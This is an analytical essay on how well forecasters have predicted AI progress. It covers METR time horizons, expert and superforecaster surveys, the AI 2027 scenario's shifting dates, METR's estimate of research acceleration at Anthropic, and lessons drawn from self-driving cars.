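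Another forecast was nearly exceeded while the survey was still open. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On 20 April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

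The median expert's forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. That was reasonable, since Sarma and colleagues put the average doubling time on research-like tasks since 2019 at seven months. The forecast for longer tasks is harder to defend. At the same rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they didn't compare their two answers.

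The panel's headline forecast for AGI, a median date of 2050, assumed that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Without the assumption, the chance of agreement by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% around 2057.

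### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with his own and with what AI companies' leaders expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months. Experts had been closer but had still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

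| Measure | Others' typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Below Todd's | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Below Todd's | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours by May 2026 |
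| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion by end of 2026, for all leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro figure in the table is higher than GPT-5.2's 33%, perhaps because the test's problems change over time. The results fell within Todd's range for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low. His revenue forecast may turn out too high. He also said that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and AI has not yet had a large effect on output or employment.

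Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. First, AI began to improve faster in 2024. He wasn't sure whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he misjudged how much improvement a small rise in a low score can represent.

His comparison has a bias that he doesn't discuss. A forecast of 33% by the end of 2030 can prove too low in 2025, but it can't prove too high until 2031. Anyone who reviews long-range forecasts early will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters were well calibrated. This weakens the claim that "almost everyone underestimated it", but it doesn't excuse a forecast that AI overtook five years early, since presumably few forecasters thought that was likely.

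The rule about company leaders has even weaker support, because Todd derived it after seeing the results and the leaders' statements are often too vague to score. Even so, a promise that takes up to three times as long as stated is much more accurate than Musk's promises about self-driving cars.

### Why 2% to 4% can be a large step

Suppose an AI's score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who counts percentage points will call this slow and expect 10% after three more years, while one who expects the score to keep doubling each year will predict 32%. Todd argues that the second approach is closer to how AI improves, so that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

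An AI's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve if the problems vary in difficulty, with most in the middle, and the AI's ability improves steadily. At first it solves only a few easy problems. It then gets through the large middle group quickly, and slows down again when only the hardest are left. Adoption of a new product follows a similar curve, but with a test the forecaster knows the ceiling, which is 100%.

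Doublings stop being useful near that ceiling, since a score of 60% can't double. The odds, or the number of problems solved for each one failed, work over the whole range:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor in every equal period.

| Change in score | Points added | Share solved multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
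| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

FrontierMath scores fit this pattern quite well. The best score was 2% in late 2024, about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The odds of a correct answer grew about 34-fold in the first year or so and about 23-fold in the next nine months, which is a fairly steady rate. Someone who looked only at the 2% score could easily have thought that AI had hardly started to make progress on these problems.

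This reasoning is reliable only when there are enough problems. With 15 problems, an AI that has solved one doubles its score by solving just one more, which may be luck.

### Closer forecasts for 2025

A different group predicted benchmarks well. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people what would happen by the end of the year. All the questions resolved at the same time, so the results don't favour underestimates in the way Todd's do. Epoch AI's review, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

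| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
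| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores, including FrontierMath's to 24%, which made the later forecasts easier to make.

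The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated number for OpenAI. The companies' correct combined annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many people expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from there would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

The same people overestimated how much the public would worry. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were probably more excited about AI than most forecasters, and they may have assumed that others would soon share their concerns.

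These results make it hard to judge long-range forecasts by the accuracy of short-range ones. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made short-range forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades on AGI because one of them thinks benchmarks measure little of what a worker does.

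### What surveys of AI researchers measure

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers about the distant milestones. It questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, up from about 700 in a survey fourteen months earlier. Between the two surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116.

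Part of the shift could come from who answered, since the later survey drew on six conferences and journals and the earlier one on two. But the questions were mostly identical, and both ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in between, so many researchers had probably changed their minds. It is reasonable to change a forecast after surprising news, but the 2060 date can't have been very reliable if a little over a year of news was enough to move it by 13 years.

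Researchers expect full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, and this gap is harder to explain. The survey defines labour as fully automated when machines could carry out every occupation, whether or not employers use them. High-level machine intelligence requires machines that can do every task, and occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

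*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so no single researcher need have been inconsistent. The word "labour" may have made some respondents think of robots, laws, trade unions and employers' reluctance. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, although the definition covers only what machines could do. If careful readers can misread the question, busy respondents probably did too.

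The form of the question affects the answers, as does its wording. Some survey respondents give the years by which an AI milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, while others give the chance that it will happen within a given number of years. The second group's answers tend to imply later dates, though a researcher with a settled belief would give the same forecast either way.

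Even the median depends on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how they turn each person's three pairs of years and probabilities into a full curve and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement. Suppose one researcher spreads the probability evenly from 2030 to 2040 and another spreads it evenly from 2060 to 2160. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2040, while averaging their median dates gives about 2072, 32 years later.

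### The forecast for unsolved mathematics

Researchers' worst known error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them predicted when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a $1 million prize. According to Todd, their median prediction was about 2054.

Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, gives a firmer comparison because its proof has been formally verified. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, on 20 November (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It was written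 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The researchers had expected to wait about 30 years but waited less than two.

We can't tell from a median alone how surprised the researchers should have been. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about 2.3% a year, or between 4% and 5% by November 2026. One miss at those odds can't show that they were badly calibrated, but it is consistent with the tournament, where the mathematics olympiad was also the biggest surprise.

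Few people did much better. The median expert on the monthly panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86. He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, might be quite different from finding new ideas. In July 2025, former Google head Eric Schmidt did predict the breakthrough, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

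A computer-checked proof may still not satisfy stricter resolution criteria. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The panel's wording allows substantial help, so the Riemann proof settles the panel's question but may not settle the one on Metaculus. The median forecast of the 17 Metaculus forecasters was December 2035, but it doesn't show how much of that wait they expected for the mathematics and how much for independence and publication.

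### Why these scores don't calibrate forecasts of AGI

Sarma and colleagues argue that none of this shows whether forecasts of AGI are well calibrated. AGI will arrive at most once, and it hasn't yet, so there are no outcomes to check those forecasts against. Older predictions offer little help because most were informal and vague. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 such predictions, which found experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

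This argument depends somewhat on the definition. If existing systems already qualify, as argued in *Nature*, then the event has already happened and most of the old forecasts put it too late. The argument holds for transformative AI, measured by its effect on the economy.

Their other main objection is that skill at short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Someone who is well calibrated on whether an AI will pass 90% on MMLU within a year can still be badly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence.

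People are good at forecasting short-term questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts broadly matched how often events happened, but were biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences. AI systems now forecast ordinary questions at least as well as the best people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that researchers still need to learn how the systems' accuracy declines on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

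A follow-up to the 2022 tournament tested whether short-term questions could settle disagreements about long-term ones. It brought together 22 people from two groups, one that put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and another that put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the best question due by 2030 would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

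The sceptics' answers help to explain why. They said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers concluded that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they saw only about a 1% chance of that happening by 2030. Their expected change was therefore about 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009 percentage points. Because the sceptics were almost sure of the answer, the question was of little use for settling the dispute in advance.

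It is also unclear whether to give more weight to forecasts from AI researchers, who know the technology, or from superforecasters, who are good at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for choosing between them on AGI. The tournament's AI results favour the experts, but only on four closely related questions.

The tournament will provide another test in 2030, when it settles a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, which is almost no evidence.

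## The AI 2027 scenario and why its authors' dates keep moving

Daniel Kokotajlo's small group, the AI Futures Project, revises its forecasts in public several times a year and usually explains why. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), its best-known forecast, is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its programming and then speeds up its research until it reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the companies slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme.

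The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians for AGI were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The title led many readers to think that they expected the whole scenario to happen by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 when he began the first draft in January 2024, and it slipped to 2028 two months before publication. The team considered moving the story back a year, but decided that this would take a lot of work and wouldn't change its main points.

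### Nineteen months of revisions

The team's dates refer to several milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
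- AGI, in the team's sense, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the team's model, and discussions with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
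| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in programming |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways to estimate the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

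The AI Futures Project compiled the AGI dates itself, partly from old posts and tweets. The 2026 revisions come from three updates: *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's AGI date moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's moved three and a half. Between January and August 2026, both reversed direction, and each moved his date for an automated coder about two years earlier. In November, each author put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 between 35% and 65%, so some now have a median close to Kokotajlo's original one.

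In the last two rows, the team assumes that AI developers go as fast as is technically possible, a condition it has used since August. Before then, it hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for government intervention, so a small part of the shift may come from a change in what it was forecasting.

Some movement is normal even when a forecaster learns nothing surprising. If you think AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in any given year, your median is always about 4.3 years away, and each year without AGI pushes the date back by a year. But this can't explain a date that slips two and a half years in nine months, or one that moves closer.

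To the team's credit, its dates have moved in both directions, whereas Musk's kept moving later. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make that revision now. By this standard, Lifland was probably too slow to update earlier on. His AGI median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031, getting earlier each time. He had started by discounting the views of people who work on AI, using the rule of thumb that they tend to believe in short timelines.

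### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 made many predictions that its team could check along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of real progress on each quantity with the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

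In February 2026 the AI 2027 team estimated that overall progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. The figure depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging the predictions individually rather than by category already gave 75%, and their median was 84%. One prediction has two grades because the team's published graph contained an error. AI's time horizon on programming tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central forecast but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

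By August the team's range was 70% to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But the team had by then dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, presumably including the one for SWE-bench, so part of the improvement may come from a change in what it counted. Its worst error was about public attention to AI, which had grown less than it expected on the survey it used. China's government also merges the country's AI projects in the scenario, but had not done so in reality.

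The team estimates a milestone's date by dividing the time it takes in the scenario by the actual pace of progress, measured as a fraction of the scenario's pace. Its figures imply that coding is automated about 20 months into the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that would take 27 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 33 months, until early 2028. This is a useful check on other methods, but it assumes that progress will stay at the same fraction of the scenario's pace even as AI research in the scenario accelerates sharply.

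### From a trend to a date

The team's main forecasts come from a mathematical model. In its original form, the calculation has three parts:

1. Measure a trend in what AI can do, such as the growth of its time horizon.
2. Choose the time horizon at which AI could replace human programmers.
3. Allow for feedback, because AI that helps with AI research makes the trend itself go faster.

Time horizons have grown quickly. For tasks that the AI completes half the time, Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Kokotajlo's threshold requires 80% success, and the best published horizon at that level was about 3 hours in May 2026.

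Estimates of the doubling time depend on which years you include. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A later post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put it at about three and a half months for recent models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If reasoning models were a one-time improvement in method, the faster trend may not last.

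The threshold is more of a guess, since nobody has seen an AI replace a company's programmers. Suppose it is 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Getting there from 3 hours takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 3), or 9.4, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the wait is 38 months, and if each takes seven months it is 66. For the feedback, suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before:

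months = 4 × (1 − 0.9^9.4) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 25

Starting from May 2026, the three answers are June 2028, July 2029 and November 2031. The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months at seven each | Months at four each | Months if doublings shorten by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 7.4 | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| 2,000 hours | 9.4 | 66 | 38 | 25 |
| 6,000 hours | 11.0 | 77 | 44 | 27 |

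The choice of column matters more than the choice of row. With shortening doublings, raising the threshold twelvefold adds only five months. The formula never gives more than 40 months, however high the threshold, because the doublings eventually take almost no time. A model with this kind of feedback therefore predicts that AI will reach any time horizon by a fixed date. That is impossible if taken literally, and the assumption behind it, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, is very hard to check against a few years of data.

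Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision shows how such choices affect a real forecast. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered his threshold from three years of work to one. The first change came from new measurements, but the second was a judgement based on how good one AI, Opus 4.6, seemed to him. In the simple version without feedback, the two changes cut the wait from 60 months to 38. His published median moved by about a year and a half.

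### The same model with different inputs

By August the team thought the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a guide. It wasn't clear how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The measurements are also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

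The team's preferred replacement was coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model assumes the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

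The current uplift is surprisingly uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which may well be too high. The same calculation gives very different dates depending on which figure is used.

| Current uplift | Doublings needed | Date of an automated coder |
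|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (low end of METR's study) | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The team members also disagreed about the inputs. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland chose later dates than the model gave to allow for undiscovered mistakes in it.

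Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the team conceded that it might have leaned subconsciously towards its existing views. The methods also fed into the same model of how AI speeds up research, so an error in that model would affect all three. Three months later, a METR report suggested that the model had underestimated how much AI was speeding up research, though the team couldn't confidently explain why.

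### A speed-up that the model thought unlikely

METR staff worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

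| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR also listed ways it might be overstating the speed-up. The gains might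 apply only to work that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

The AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

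Other forecasters had also expected less. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

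When something happens that a model gave a probability under 4%, either the model or the measurement is wrong, and the team mostly concluded that the model was. It kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth between May and November. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

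The team should have doubted the measurement as well as the model. If a large speed-up has a 4% chance, and a report is ten times as likely to appear when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, the report raises that chance to 29%, because odds of 4 to 96 become 40 to 96. The team had good reasons to go above 29%. It had never fully trusted the model's 4%, and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times some weeks earlier. But filtering the model on 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as known. If METR's figure for all developers is nearer the truth, the same 80% calculation gives 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

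Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could also mean that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The company's unreleased models make a steeper trend more likely.

The new estimate also reversed the team's view of its scenario. In August, the team found that AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind the scenario, further behind than almost anything else it measured. In November, it put the speed-up five months ahead. The speed-up itself can't have changed that much in three months, so most of the difference must come from better information about what was happening inside one company.

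### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation. Her argument goes as follows:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
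2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power follows its old trend, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. The easiest improvements come first, so keeping up the faster pace requires more and more work. The speed-up needed by now may be about ten times.

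Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is close, though such self-reports are often too high. If Cotra is right, AI already does a lot of research work, and a better AI could soon do much more.

The second step is the easiest to question. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is a separate use of the chips. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, and the company has twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend would have given it. The researchers' work then needs to be only about three times as fast (2.5² ÷ 2), instead of six. AI would still be helping, but the feedback would be weaker and more dependent on buying chips.

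Karthik Tadepalli's other objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. The team's model treats AGI as a further milestone in the same progression. Many people with later timelines think that an AI would first need data from other kinds of work, which it can't collect just by doing AI research. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them little reason to change their minds. The objection seems right, and it explains why the team is less sure about AGI by the end of 2027 than about a superhuman AI researcher.

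### Ege Erdil's later dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback will run as far as Kokotajlo expects. The two discussed it with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree about whether AI will keep finding ways to get more research out of the same chips and data until years of progress take months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that these gains would continue for long. He gives about a 20% chance that this feedback will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

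Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, thirteen years later than the team's dates, but much of that gap may come from the definitions, since full automation presumably includes physical work and the team's milestones cover only mental work. Their probabilities for the same event before 2029 are a better measure of their disagreement, and both men said the difference wasn't huge.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

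## How far driving is a guide to AI

People draw two lessons about AI from self-driving cars. One is that AI will also take longer than its makers promise. The other is that people who dismiss a technology after it misses its predicted dates then underestimate its later progress. Both lessons fit the history of self-driving cars, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee has drawn both.

*The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated*, published in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI in 2023, warned against giving up on self-driving cars when many people saw them as an expensive failure. Two years later, Lee gave the opposite warning about AI in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025), writing that the AI industry's mood felt a lot like that of the self-driving industry in 2018. He had shared the earlier excitement about self-driving cars. He started covering them more closely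 in 2017 because he thought they were about to become a large business, and he was thrilled by Waymo's plan to buy up to 62,000 minivans.

### The case that AI will also be late

Excitement alone is weak evidence of delays, since people also get excited about technologies that arrive on time. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work, gave a better reason to expect them. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he predicted a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. An agent is an AI that carries out tasks by itself, and Karpathy meant one that a company could use like an employee or an intern. He said agents couldn't yet do this because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them.

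Karpathy based his argument partly on the march of nines in self-driving, which causes the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. He counted software that people rely on among these cases, because one mistake could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel objected that today's models already have basic perception and common sense, so putting AI into a new job might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy only partly agreed. His figure of ten years was a guess based on about 15 years of watching AI predictions, and he said "it just feels like a decade to me".

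Part of that forecast was soon out of date. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* called his change of mind a "dramatic reversal". Karpathy added that there were "a number of asterisks", and programming is only one job, so he could still be right about an all-round AI employee.

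Steady progress in reliability can produce a sudden change in what an agent can do. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. This tenfold cut in the error rate can make a coding agent useful, but a robotaxi needs several more such cuts before it can carry anyone safely.

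After Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco, AEI's *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while* went further and concluded from driving that there was still a long way to go "to make useful AI". By 2026 this was plainly wrong for programming and mathematics.

The leaders of AI companies have been much more accurate about AI than Elon Musk was about self-driving cars, and anyone who expects AI to be late has to explain why. The best explanation is that robotaxi companies promised a finished service, while most of the AI forecasts that have come due are about test scores and revenue. Forecasts that AI will do someone's whole job without supervision are much more like Ford's promise for 2021, and few of them have come due.

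The argument from driving sometimes also assumes that driving is easier than science or engineering, so AI should master it first. In his 2023 review of his robotaxi bets, Paul Christiano cited Moravec's paradox and argued that driving could easily be as hard as either. Events in November 2026 support him. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways nine days before Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

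### The case against giving up too soon

*Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021), a post on the neurologist Steven Novella's blog, explains why people might first expect too much of a technology and then too little. They assume that progress will continue at the same rate, although the remaining work gets harder. Novella's example is an American football field on which the first ten-yard segment is its normal length and each later one is twice as long as the one before, so the last is 5,120 yards. Someone at the 90-yard line seems nearly finished but has covered only 5,110 of 10,230 yards, or about half the distance. That person will promise to finish too soon, and when the date passes, people who believed the promise may conclude that the work will never be finished.

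Novella expected the cars to arrive eventually, but his post also shows how easy it is to miss progress during a period of disappointment. In August 2021 he wrote that fully autonomous driving was "not yet a reality" and by consensus at least a decade away, and that the cars might start on motorways because city streets were too chaotic. By then, Waymo had been carrying the public in driverless cars in the suburbs of Phoenix for ten months. It started on city streets and still has trouble on motorways.

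Some doubters haven't changed their minds. The transport writer Christian Wolmar republished his 2023 article in September, and wrote in *Are driverless cars still on a road to nowhere?* (Wolmar 2026) that he still thought he was on the right track. He is right that driverless cars "ruling the roads" remains a dream, since robotaxis still do only a tiny share of American driving. But "nowhere" is much harder to defend when robotaxis operate in 15 large cities.

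For AI, Todd makes a more useful argument than an appeal to history. In March 2025 he wrote that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028:

- training models on more data
- reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers
- giving models longer to think
- building software that lets them act as agents

Many readers accused him of believing company hype, but his numbers turned out too low. Readers who doubted him could check each source of progress for signs that it was running out, which they couldn't do with a general rule that doubters are usually wrong.

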